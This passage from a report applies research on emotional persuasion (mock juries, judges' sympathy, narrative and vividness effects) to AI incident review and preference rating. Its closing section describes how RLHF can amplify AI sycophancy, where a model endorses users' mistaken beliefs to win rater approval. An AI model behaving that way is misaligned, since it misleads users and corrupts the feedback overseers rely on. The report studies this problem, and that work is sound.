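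This one null result doesn't overturn the other research on photographs. A 2018 meta-analysis by Rebecca Grady and colleagues found that people who saw the pictures decided for the prosecution or the plaintiff significantly more often. Most of the experiments it covered concerned criminal trials. Salerno and Phalen found only three earlier experiments on civil cases, all with student participants and two of them decades old. The clearest effects came from pictures that showed an injured child's whole body, and the effects were less consistent when the picture showed only a hand or, in their own study, a leg. It may also matter that their comparison group saw neutral photographs, which alone would narrow the gap if Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's result is right.

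Phalen, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, looked for the same pattern in a much larger sample of 2,041 mock jurors across three civil cases. They asked participants about anger and similar feelings towards the defendant. Participants who felt worse about the defendant agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence and less with the defence's, even on points unrelated to the defendant's behaviour. They also found the defendant liable more often and awarded more money.

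The study had no likeable version of the defendant for comparison, so this too is a correlation. Participants also reported their feelings after giving their verdicts. Phalen and colleagues draw on a theory that people adjust both their feelings and their reading of the facts until the two fit together. If that's right, asking a reviewer afterwards whether emotion affected her verdict won't reveal much, because the verdict may already have changed the emotion she reports.

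Phalen and colleagues randomised only whether participants watched a video in which a judge asked if they could put their biases aside and apply the law. The few who said no left the study. Among those who said yes, the link between feelings and evidence was no weaker than among participants who hadn't watched the video. Salerno's group had earlier seen preliminary signs, in a criminal case, that an instruction specifically about the biasing effect of photographs might remove that effect. Unlike a general promise to be fair, a warning about a named feature gives people something to watch for.

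Members of the same group reported in 2023 that mock jurors' emotional reactions to photographs of a victim depended on the victim's race. A test that uses only one victim could therefore miss an effect or exaggerate it. This is a reason to vary who the distressed user is in an AI review, as well as how distressed they sound.

### Victim impact statements

A victim impact statement describes what a crime has done to the victim or the victim's family. US law treats such statements as relevant, unlike the severed leg. The Supreme Court barred them from death penalty hearings in *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), then reversed itself in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). It reasoned that because defendants may present evidence of their good character, prosecutors should be able to show the harm they did. By the court's criteria, a jury that sentences more harshly after a moving statement hasn't necessarily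 made an error.

It is unclear whether victim impact statements make juries sentence more harshly. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* (Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research, including a meta-analysis of 36 studies by Kunst and colleagues. Of 24 experiments on the death penalty, seven found that mock jurors chose it more often after hearing a statement, and 17 found no effect. Of seven experiments on other sentences, five found harsher ones. If the statements had no effect, about one of the 24 death penalty experiments should have produced a significant result by chance, rather than seven. But small experiments often miss real effects, and journals tend to prefer positive results, so a count like this can mislead in either direction. Kunst and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to determine the statements'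 overall effect.

Skorinko and colleagues then ran four experiments with 881 participants in total. In the first, everyone read about the same murder and read statements from the victim's fiancée and father. In the low-impact version, the fiancée said only that the couple had been planning to marry, and the father said that he was devastated and struggling to keep up at work. In the high-impact version, she described how the murder had destroyed her plans for the future, and he described what it had done to his and his wife's mental health. Participants who read the high-impact statements rated the defendant as more culpable, and a second experiment with an armed robbery gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, high-impact statements also led to more death sentences.

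The culpability result is more troubling. The family's harm is arguably a reason for a heavier sentence, but a father's skill at describing his grief doesn't make the defendant more responsible for the killing. Reviewers could make a similar mistake when they score an AI incident. A detailed account of what a user suffered helps them judge severity, but it is much less useful for judging whether the model's behaviour caused the harm. A form with a single box for "seriousness" would combine these two judgments.

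Research on real cases mostly points to weaker effects. The meta-analysis included five studies of case files from the United States and Australia, and none found an association between victim impact statements and sentences. Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells (2003) interviewed people who had served on capital juries in South Carolina and found no significant relation between victim impact evidence and death sentences. A later study of more than 1,000 sentencing decisions, by Dufour and colleagues, found that sentences were longer when there were more statements, and that it mattered whether the statements were read aloud or submitted in writing. But it also found that victims were more likely to make statements when the crime was severe. Severe crimes bring longer sentences anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of the statement from the effect of the crime using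 case files.

In May 2025 a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas after watching an AI-generated video of the man he had killed. Horcasitas had shot Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury had convicted him of manslaughter. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote what she thought her brother would have wanted to say, and the family used AI to deliver it through a likeness of his face and voice. The likeness spoke of forgiveness and told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends. Judge Todd Lang told the family, "I loved that AI", and sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecution had asked for. The Associated Press reported that the defence filed notice of appeal within hours. Its lawyer expected the appeal court to consider whether the judge had relied improperly on the video.

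One sentencing can't show what effect the video had. The judge might have chosen ten and a half years anyway, and a message of forgiveness would seem, if anything, to be a reason for a shorter term. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare how judges respond to the same words on paper, spoken by the sister, and spoken by the likeness. The comparison with substitutes from *Old Chief* also helps here, because Wales could have told the court herself that her brother was a forgiving man. Having his likeness say it added no facts and presented her guess at his words as his own.

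### Whether judges resist better than jurors

Judges have legal training, long practice and a professional duty to put sympathy aside, so if expertise protects anyone against emotional distortion, it should protect them. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) reported the largest test of this in *Heart Versus Head*, the paper to which Maroney was replying. Over five years, they gave hypothetical cases to about 1,800 judges at training events, mostly in the United States and some in Canada. Each judge read one version of a case, answered anonymously and didn't know that other versions existed.

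The case given to the most judges involved a man who had pasted a forged US visa into his genuine Peruvian passport. The judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification card. Half were told that he was a hired killer whom a drug cartel had sent to track down someone who had stolen from it. The other half were told that he was a father trying to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. The act was identical and motive was not part of the legal definition, but 60% of the judges in the first group ruled against the man, compared with 44% in the second.

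The table gives the results of five experiments as the share of judges who ruled for the person in question.

| Legal question | Judges given the case | Less sympathetic person | More sympathetic person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a fake visa in a real passport a forged identity card? | 508 | Hired killer: 40% | Father of a sick child: 56% |
| Can a doctor's affidavit obtained after the arrest excuse marijuana possession? | 138 | Unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures: 54% | Accountant dying of bone cancer: 84% |
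| Is a jail's policy of strip-searching everyone unconstitutional? | 231 | Armed robber: 50% | Student protester: 84% |
| Should bankruptcy cancel a credit card debt? | 201 | Spring-break holidaymaker: 32% | Person caring for a sick mother: 52% |
| Was a workplace drug test lawful? | 366 | Heroin user: 45% | Marijuana user: 56% |

The strip-search figures are for plaintiffs who sued only for themselves. The effect in a sixth experiment was closer to local loyalty than to sympathy. State judges set punitive damages against a man who had dumped toxic chemicals in a lake, and the median award was $1 million when he came from the judges' own state and $1.5 million when he came from another.

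The differences are all in the same direction, but the evidence for some is weaker. The drug-test result falls just short of conventional significance (p = .08), and about a fifth of the judges gave no answer. The result becomes significant without the New York administrative judges, who saw an earlier version with a smaller quantity of heroin. Before the strip-search experiment, the researchers tested a similar case on 60 appellate judges in Ohio, with a Catholic nun in place of the student. The nun did slightly worse than the robber. The difference wasn't significant, but it's a reminder that a person who seems sympathetic to the experimenter may not seem so to the judges.

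Experience didn't help much. In the visa case, the gap was 13 points among newly appointed judges and 16 among experienced ones. The bankruptcy judges regularly decide whether to cancel debts, but the sick mother still moved their rulings by 20 points. In the marijuana case, Canadian specialists in criminal trials treated the two defendants almost identically (74% and 76%), while New York specialists favoured the dying accountant by 81% to 38%. There were fewer than 20 Canadian specialists in each group, too few to conclude that they had found a way to resist sympathy.

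In the judges' defense, Wistrich and colleagues admit that the reason for the debt could be relevant in the bankruptcy case, since someone caring for a parent may be less likely to have planned a fraud. They also quote the English judge Patrick Devlin, who thought it would be inhumane to ignore the merits when two results are almost equally defensible. But they reply that a ruling on what counts as forgery also applies to later defendants, so if the law covers the killer's passport, it covers the father's too.

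The researchers found some evidence that judges can take this wider view if the case prompts them to. In two versions of the strip-search case, the plaintiff sued on behalf of everyone the policy affected. Support for the student fell from 84% to 65%, while support for the robber stayed at about half, though the statistical support for this pattern is only marginal (p = .07). The researchers suspect that the class action made judges picture the typical person entering a jail, who looked more like the robber than the student. Anyone approving or suspending an AI system is also making a rule for people they haven't read about, and a moving transcript may be as unrepresentative of those people as the student was of the other prisoners.

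The experiments probably exaggerate the effect of sympathy in ordinary court cases. The cases were a page long, the people in them were extreme, and the legal questions were close or the tests vague. Wistrich and colleagues expect sympathy to matter less where the law is clear, and they point out that even the contrast between a killer and a desperate father produced a difference of only 16 points. They also never asked the judges how they felt, but inferred sympathy from the descriptions of the people in the cases. Age, sex or perceived danger to the public may account for part of some results.

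### A longer look at one case

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave US federal judges a full case file and 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. (The abstract gives the number of judges as 32, and later papers give it as 31.) The file contained briefs, agreed facts, the statute, the trial judgment and an earlier decision to serve as precedent. The researchers varied which precedent the judges received and whether the defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and had gone on to work for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

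The precedent had no detectable effect. Judges upheld the Serb's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other man's. The researchers had also surveyed law professors, who predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent, policy and the usual legal considerations, but never mentioned the defendant's character.

That last finding matters for AI review, where organisers often ask reviewers to justify their scores. The judges may have believed their reasons, and the reasons may have been respectable legal arguments. But someone reading them one at a time would have found no trace of the factor that best predicted the decisions, because it showed up only in the comparison between groups.

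The size of the effect is much less certain, because the 31 judges were divided among four combinations of defendant and precedent, leaving about eight in each. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, re-examined the experiment when they gave the same case to AI models, which mostly ignored the defendant's character. Their figures imply that, when the precedent supported conviction, every judge upheld the Serb's conviction and only 40% upheld the Croat's. More judges upheld the Croat's conviction when the precedent favoured reversing it than when the precedent favoured upholding it, which Posner and Saran suspect is due to the small sample. They also point out that a judge might take remorse as a sign that the defendant had lacked criminal intent, in which case it wasn't strictly irrelevant.

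The effect shrank when the researchers recruited more judges. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, report results for the same case from 299 judges in seven countries, including the Americans. The unsympathetic defendant still did worse, but by nine points (p = .06). If the American gap was about 45 points, the gap in the other six countries was only about five by a rough calculation. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They had registered their plan in advance, which kept them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards, and they found no evidence of a sympathy effect. But with about 30 judges in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as large as the one Wistrich and colleagues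 found in the visa case.

These experiments suggest that sympathy likely sways judges on close questions, though probably not by 45 points in the typical case. For professionals who have time and a full file, an effect about as large as the one in the visa case, or smaller, seems a better guess.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the American judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who decided the same war crimes case. The students followed the precedent and paid little attention to the defendant's character. Experienced judges may feel freer to do what they think is just, while students do what their teachers have told them judges do. Or the small group of judges may have been unusual. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that the most senior person on a review panel is the least susceptible. A newcomer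 who sticks closely to the rubric might do better on this point, though worse on most others.

### From a trial to an AI review

Mock trials have well-known weaknesses as evidence about real courts. Participants usually decide alone, from a written summary, in under an hour, and their verdicts don't affect any real party. But preference raters work under much the same conditions, so the experiments are a fairly good model of preference rating. Phalen and colleagues' participants, for example, were online workers who received $4.50 for about 45 minutes.

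Members of a panel deciding whether to withdraw a system talk to each other, as real jurors do. Most of these experiments involved no deliberation, so they don't show whether discussion would help. One member might point out that the moving letter has no bearing on the error rate. But if the whole panel has read the letter and feels the same way about it, discussion could just as well make everybody more certain.

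Trials also let both sides argue their case. Salerno and Phalen's mock jurors heard from the guardrail company's chief executive and its experts as well as from the injured man. When a rater compares a warm answer with a plain one, nobody argues for the plain one, so the effects could be larger in AI review.

The number of exposures also differs. A mock juror sees a photograph of one severed leg in one case, while a red-teamer may read distressing transcripts for months. Multiplying the effect of a single photograph by the number of transcripts isn't justified, because people might get used to the material or be worn down by it, and an hour-long experiment can't show which.

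The biggest difference between trials and AI reviews is that the correct verdict in a trial is seldom known. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty could show that photographs raised convictions from 8.8% to around 40%, but not which rate was closer to the truth. Perhaps the jurors without photographs were too reluctant to convict. The organiser of an AI review can avoid this problem by planting outputs with known faults.

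Wistrich and colleagues also deliberately chose hard questions, which limits how well their percentages apply to AI review. They cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can find enough support to make it look reasonable. A rater who knows about infant botulism can't find that support for the honey answer, however kind it sounds, but one choosing the "more helpful" of two accurate answers has about as much room to follow their sympathies as a judge deciding what "forging" means.

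## Stories and single cases: what persuasion research shows

In the visa case, one group of judges read a short story about a hired killer and the other read one about a desperate father. Because both groups read a story, the experiment couldn't show whether the story form itself sways people. Persuasion researchers have tested that separately, by comparing how readily people believe a claim when it comes as a story or one person's case with how readily they believe it when it comes as an argument or a number. Their participants were mostly students, online volunteers and ordinary audiences, and hardly any had a duty to check what they read. This evidence therefore applies to AI reviewers only by analogy, and in that respect the analogy is looser than the one with mock jurors.

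### How a story can persuade without an argument

Someone arguing that shopping malls are dangerous has to offer reasons, such as crime figures, which a sceptic can dispute. A story about a single murder in a mall may make readers more nervous about malls without ever stating that claim, so they have nothing to disagree with.

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, suggest three ways that being absorbed in a story might change readers' attitudes. Absorbed readers raise fewer objections. The story resembles first-hand experience, which shapes attitudes strongly. Readers also become attached to the characters, so what the characters believe or suffer counts for more.

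People absorbed in a story often identify with a character, but Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, treat absorption and identification as distinct. A red-teamer could be absorbed in an attack scenario without starting to hope the attacker's plan will work.

In the original theory, absorbed readers lose touch with real-world facts. In Green and Appel's later, less absolute account, attention rises and falls during a story and is most focused at the suspenseful points. One study found that people who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world. Readers whose own experience contradicts the story may become critical and stop being absorbed, which should give experts some protection. A virologist will probably stop at a laboratory step that couldn't work, where a lay reader would carry on. Advertising research is consistent with this. *Characterizing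 donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* (Correa, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which story-based adverts changed the feelings of people unfamiliar with the product, but the format made no difference to experts.

### Green and Brock's experiments

Green and Brock measured absorption with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", which readers rate from 1 to 7, so totals can run from 15 to 105. Their main story, "Murder at the Mall", is a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death. Readers scored about 74 on average. When the researchers replaced the murder with a clown blowing bubbles, the average fell to 62.

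In the first three experiments, everyone read about the murder, and the researchers compared the more absorbed half with the less absorbed half. When the results were combined, the more absorbed readers thought stabbings were more common, wanted tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients and saw the world as less just. Telling readers that the story was fiction made no consistent difference.

The second experiment is the most relevant to review. After finishing the story, 69 students went back and circled anything that rang false. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 passages each, and the less absorbed about 10.5. This shows that absorbed readers were readier to accept the text, which looks like a difference in threshold. It doesn't show that absorption makes people miss errors, because the story was true and Green and Brock hadn't planted any errors in it. Testing discrimination,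 meaning whether absorbed readers are also worse at telling a sound scenario from a broken one, would require a story with a known fault.

These comparisons don't show that absorption caused the beliefs, either. Perhaps people who already feared violence were drawn in more. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students and found that earlier beliefs didn't predict absorption. But they twice failed to control absorption through instructions. Some students told to look for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old said they had got caught up in the murder and forgotten the task.

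The fourth experiment succeeded with a milder story, about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe who refuse to eat each other. Looking for hard words lowered readers' absorption from about 64 to 59. On a 7-point scale of agreement with the story's values, ordinary readers averaged 4.86, those looking for hard words 4.65, and people who hadn't read the story 4.50. So the story raised agreement by about a third of a point, and looking for hard words removed slightly more than half of that. However, the readers looking for hard words also remembered slightly less of the story, and once the researchers adjusted for recall, the difference in agreement between the two groups of readers was no longer significant (p = .10).

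Later attempts have had mixed results. Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, called the causal evidence sparse, because many experimenters had either failed to change absorption or changed it without changing beliefs. Their own experiment manipulated absorption without changing the story, by first showing people a good or bad review of it. Absorption and identification then mediated an effect on readers' sense of control over their lives. Absorption probably explains some of a story's persuasive effect, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's reputation suggests.

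### Do stories beat other messages?

*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* examines 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023, and more have appeared since. Many of them address different questions, and it's easy to cite a result that compares a story with no message as if it compared the story with a plain message of the same content.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experimental comparisons of radio, television and film stories, with 24,380 participants. It tested separately whether stories persuade and whether they persuade better than plain messages. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved people by 0.236 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% interval 0.139 to 0.332). Compared with a non-narrative message carrying equivalent content, stories had an advantage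 of 0.231, but that estimate rested on only 14 comparisons and its interval ran from −0.133 to 0.595. For beliefs alone, the advantage over a plain message was 0.008, with an interval that also leaves room for a moderate effect either way, so nobody knows yet whether stories persuade better than plain messages with the same content.

Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main strength of stories is that they attract people who would have avoided a lecture. If so, most of that strength disappears in a review, since a paid reviewer has to read the file whatever form it takes. But the effect was about 0.32 in laboratories, where people also have to sit through the material, and 0.11 in the field.

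Reviewers mostly read text, and stories seem to persuade less in text. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that exposure to a story correlated with beliefs at .17 and with attitudes at .19. But *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which pooled 25 studies, found an overall correlation of only .063 and no significant effect for printed stories.

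Almost none of this research involved people whose judgements have official consequences. An exception is Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), who compared how US state legislators, a national sample of adults and online participants responded to the same messages. The effects varied substantially between the samples, which is a good reason not to apply a pooled average to a review panel.

### Anecdotes against statistics

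Studies comparing stories with statistics have produced mixed results. In 1997, Allen pooled 15 investigations and found a small advantage for statistics (r = .101). *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. For an AI review, that would mean a moving case affects a panel's estimate of the error rate less than its willingness to suspend the system. The split isn't absolute, though. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found that stories in environmental messages raised people's perception of risk as well as their intentions.

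*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 61 papers, found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally engaged because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the outcome affected them personally. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or the outcome affected other people.

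When a reviewer reads about a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, the threat is severe and concerns health, which favors the anecdote, but the person at risk is somebody else, which favors statistics. The meta-analysis doesn't settle which matters more. Some of the same researchers argued earlier, in *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014), that high stakes lead people to rely on anecdotes even when they have more accurate statistics. If a reviewer feels personally invested in the decision, the anecdote may therefore still be more persuasive.

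These studies measure how far a message moves people towards what it recommends, so none of them shows that the more persuasive form made people less accurate. A story about a child with whooping cough, for example, can move parents towards a correct belief about vaccines.

### A conspiracy story that persuaded nobody

In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) expected an episode of *The X-Files* featuring a global elite, hidden alien technology and murdered witnesses to make viewers more inclined to believe in conspiracies. In the first study, 41 Belgians answered questions about such beliefs before watching and 37 answered after. Those who had already watched believed slightly less (4.35 against 4.83 on a 7-point scale, p = .086). A second study, with 166 British participants, found no effect in either direction. The combined data were 20 times more likely if the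 episode had no effect than if it increased belief in conspiracies.

Adornetti objects that the researchers never measured what the groups believed beforehand, so the viewers may have started out more sceptical. That is possible in a study of 78 people, but the researchers randomly assigned who watched first, and a chance imbalance would have had to mask a real effect twice. The second group saw only the last eight minutes of the episode, after a written recap, so the null result may not hold for a story people have time to become absorbed in.

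Nera and colleagues think that the aliens made the plot too implausible and that the episode offered no good arguments for sceptics. They also found that people already prone to conspiracy theories enjoyed the episode more, mainly because they found it more plausible and coherent. Similarly, a reviewer who already thinks a model is deceptive may find a story about its scheming unusually convincing. In that case, the story would have influenced her verdict less than it seemed to.

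### When only the order of the evidence changes

Stories can also affect a verdict without anyone being absorbed or moved. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story rather than adding it up piece by piece. The story has triggering events, goals, actions and outcomes, and jurors fill its gaps from what they know about the world. They then learn the possible verdicts from the judge and choose the one that best fits their story. Jurors are more confident when the story covers most of the evidence, is coherent and has no good alternative.

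In 1988 they tested this with 130 students, who all heard the same evidence from a murder trial about a stabbing after a bar quarrel. Each side's evidence came either in the order of events (story order) or in the order witnesses had testified in court (witness order). The table shows the share of students who found the defendant guilty of murder.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
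|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The conviction rate differed by 47 percentage points between the two extremes. With about 32 students in each group, the margin of error is roughly 22 points either way, so the true effect could be much smaller and still be large. When both sides used the same order, the rates were nearly equal (59% and 63%). The difference came from which side's story was easier to put together.

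This report counts the effect as a distortion because the order of testimony has no bearing on guilt, but the distortion comes from narrative, not emotion. An AI approval could easily reproduce it by accident. Suppose the panel receives all the facts, but the developer's account of an incident is told as a story from first warning to final repair, while the evidence against the system is split among a user complaint, a log and two appendices.

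### One named child

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one particular person in need than to a larger number described by statistics. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported the best-known demonstration in 2007. They paid people five dollars for an unrelated survey and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14 and those who read both gave $1.43. Adding the statistics seemed to reduce people's sympathy for Rokia without making them feel any for the millions.

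Later studies have found that identifying a victim has little or no effect on average. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis put the average effect at r = .05, or about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in people's responses. The effect was larger in the cases charities favour, such as a photograph of a single poor child. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiments in a preregistered study of about a thousand people and found essentially no effect. Another preregistered study failed to replicate a 2005 experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov on single victims and groups.

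A small effect may remain for some victims and some requests, but the claim that one named user will reliably outweigh a thousand anonymous ones is too weak a basis for designing a review. Deciding how much of five dollars to give away is also a poor model of reviewing, because there is no correct amount to give.

### The elusive effect of vividness

In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on whether vivid messages persuade better than dull ones. They called the effect "elusive" because most of the experiments hadn't found it. A later study that Taylor worked on suggested why people still believe in it. Participants expected a colourful message to be more persuasive to other people, even though it was no more persuasive to the participants themselves. An organiser who feels sure that a lurid transcript will sway the reviewers could be making the same mistake.

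Some experiments do find that vivid details sway people. Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis (1986) gave participants arguments about whether a mother was fit to keep custody of her son, and added vivid but irrelevant details to the arguments on one side or the other. The details shifted judgements towards the side that had them. They also made the arguments easier to remember, but the better memory didn't explain the shift. This counts against the usual explanation that vivid material sways people because it comes to mind first.

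Vivid wording can also make a message less persuasive. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly (1993) found this effect when people weren't concentrating, apparently because the wording distracted them from the point. Later work by Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues found that vividness makes a message more persuasive when it illustrates the main claim and less persuasive when it embellishes something else. As with the courtroom photographs, vividness has an effect in some conditions, but more detail doesn't reliably mean more influence.

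Taylor and Thompson noticed one exception, which was that case histories often had more influence than statistics. They doubted that vividness was the reason, since people may underuse statistics no matter how vivid the alternative is.

### One incident, reported twice

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot, and a panel has to decide whether to withdraw its current version and go back to the previous one. (The case and its figures are invented.) The first incident report reads like this:

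Halina is 74 and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. One Sunday evening, when her back hurt and the pharmacy was shut, she told a chatbot what she was taking and chatted for a while about her garden. Then she asked whether ibuprofen would help. The chatbot said it was a good choice for back pain and wished her a restful night. Three days later her daughter found her on the bathroom floor, bleeding internally.

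The second report is a table covering three months of use for each version.

| | Previous version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about combining medicines | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Random sample checked by pharmacists | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Dangerous answers in the sample | 30 (0.6%) | 10 (0.2%) |
| Estimated dangerous answers in total | 300 | 100 |

The story suggests that the chatbot lost track of the warfarin during a long conversation, which engineers can test, and it shows how a "dangerous answer" can harm someone. The panel may also conclude that the chatbot caused the bleed, which is plausible but not certain, since warfarin can cause bleeding by itself. The panel may also come to think that this happens often. If it acted on that impression and restored the previous version, the expected result would be about 200 more dangerous answers every three months.

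The mistake there is neglecting how common the event is, and a little arithmetic shows how little one case says about it. If each conversation has a chance *p* of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 50,000 conversations, that chance is over 99% whether *p* is 0.2% or only 0.01%. A story like Halina's was almost bound to turn up either way, so the panel can't use it to tell which rate is right. In a pilot with 50 conversations, the chance would be about 9.5% at the higher rate and 0.5% at the lower one, so the same story would favour the higher rate by about 19 to 1. If the panel only needs to know whether the chatbot can ever make this mistake, one confirmed case is enough, however many conversations there were.

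People don't seem to allow for how typical a case is unless prompted. In a 1980 experiment by Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett, participants read a detailed account of one woman on welfare and became more negative about welfare recipients in general. It made little difference whether the researchers had told them her case was typical or highly unusual.

The table can also mislead, because the panel may treat 0.2% as everybody's risk. Suppose the pharmacists now sort their sample by medicine and find that 8 of the 10 dangerous answers concerned blood thinners, which came up in only 250 of the 5,000 conversations. For those users the rate is 3.2%, or about one conversation in 31. For everyone else it is about 0.04%. Someone who had read only the table might have approved the chatbot without restrictions, whereas Halina's story shows which group is in danger. The better decision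 is probably to keep the current version but stop it answering questions about blood thinners until the engineers have fixed the fault.

A paired-version test of the story form needs two reports with the same relevant facts. *An Experimental Test of the Persuasive Effect of Source Similarity* (Lu, 2013) came close to this with a blog about running. One version told a story that ended with the runner meeting a deer, and the other presented the material as 15 bullet points of the same total length. The story produced more positive thoughts and stronger identification with the blogger. For the pharmacy, both reports would include the full table, the warfarin, the long conversation and the bleed, but only one would include the garden, the Sunday evening and the bathroom floor. The panel should also estimate the error rate before deciding what to do. If the story changes the decision but the estimate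 stays at 0.2%, the panel still knows how rare the event is, so showing it the table again won't help.

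## Collecting preference ratings: how a liking for warmth enters training data

Anyone who doubts the pharmacy panel's one decision can check it against the table, but a preference rater makes hundreds of small decisions, and once a reward model has learned from them, its scores are hard to trace back to the rater's reasons. The evidence on preference ratings is more direct than the evidence from courtrooms and story experiments, because much of it comes from people rating AI answers, for pay or as ordinary users. But few of the studies are experiments on raters, so they are better evidence of what raters choose than of why.

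### How much voters like a cheerful answer

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the answer they prefer. In 2025 it published an analysis of how votes varied with the tone of the answers. A language model had sorted the answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers beat negative ones but lost to every other tone. Their loss to very negative answers was narrow, and probably occurred because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

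Under the reward formula from the first section, the 64% preference corresponds to a reward difference equal to the log-odds, ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.58. On a chess-style rating scale, where a 400-point gap means tenfold odds, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36), or about 100 points.

Those 100 points aren't all due to tone, since the better models may also happen to be the more cheerful ones. To separate the two, Arena extended a method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had developed for length and formatting. The ordinary leaderboard gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. The controlled version adds a term for style:

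P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength(A) − strength(B) + γ × z))

Here *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly votes follow it. For length, Li and colleagues divide the difference by the total, so 520 words against 500 counts as about 0.02 and 40 against 20 as 0.33. A regression then finds the strengths and γ that best fit the votes. This works only because each model's tone varies from answer to answer. If one model were always cheerful and its rivals never were, no calculation could separate a liking for the model from a liking for cheerfulness.

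When Arena controlled for formatting, emojis and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone still had a strong effect when the analysis left formatting out. But Arena acknowledges that the data are observational, and cheerful answers may be better in ways the regression doesn't measure. For example, a chatbot may sound more cheerful when it has fixed someone's code than when it has to explain why it can't. Only a paired-version test, which compares the same answer in two tones, would isolate the effect of tone.

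Other data suggest a weaker preference. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only slightly more joy and love in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones in a set of human comparisons. It also found that sentiment, politeness and length each had limited influence on its own.

Arena gives voters no written criteria, so a user who votes for the friendlier answer hasn't made an error. Such votes become a problem when a developer treats them as a measure of accuracy or trains a health chatbot on them.

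### How training can enlarge a small preference

Suppose raters prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief to answers that correct it, by the same 64 to 36. A reward model that fits their choices will give the agreeing answers about 0.58 more reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimisation acts on that difference. The paper defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but its basic result applies to any feature an answer either has or lacks, including warmth.

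In the idealised form of RLHF they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The results below assume that the starting model agrees with the mistaken user in 20% of its answers and that every agreeing answer earns a reward 0.58 higher than every correction.

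| Weight on drift (β) | Answers that agree with the mistaken user |
|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 20% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 72% |

So raters who choose the agreeable answer 64% of the time can move a model from being agreeable 20% of the time to 72%. The result depends a good deal on the starting rate, since a model that agreed in only 0.1% of its answers would reach about 1% under the strongest setting in the table.

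Real answers don't all earn the same reward. In general, agreement increases if the average of e^(r/β) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections. When optimisation is weak, comparing the average rewards is enough. In the ideal case, those averages depend on the average log-odds of raters' choices, so a few strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences.

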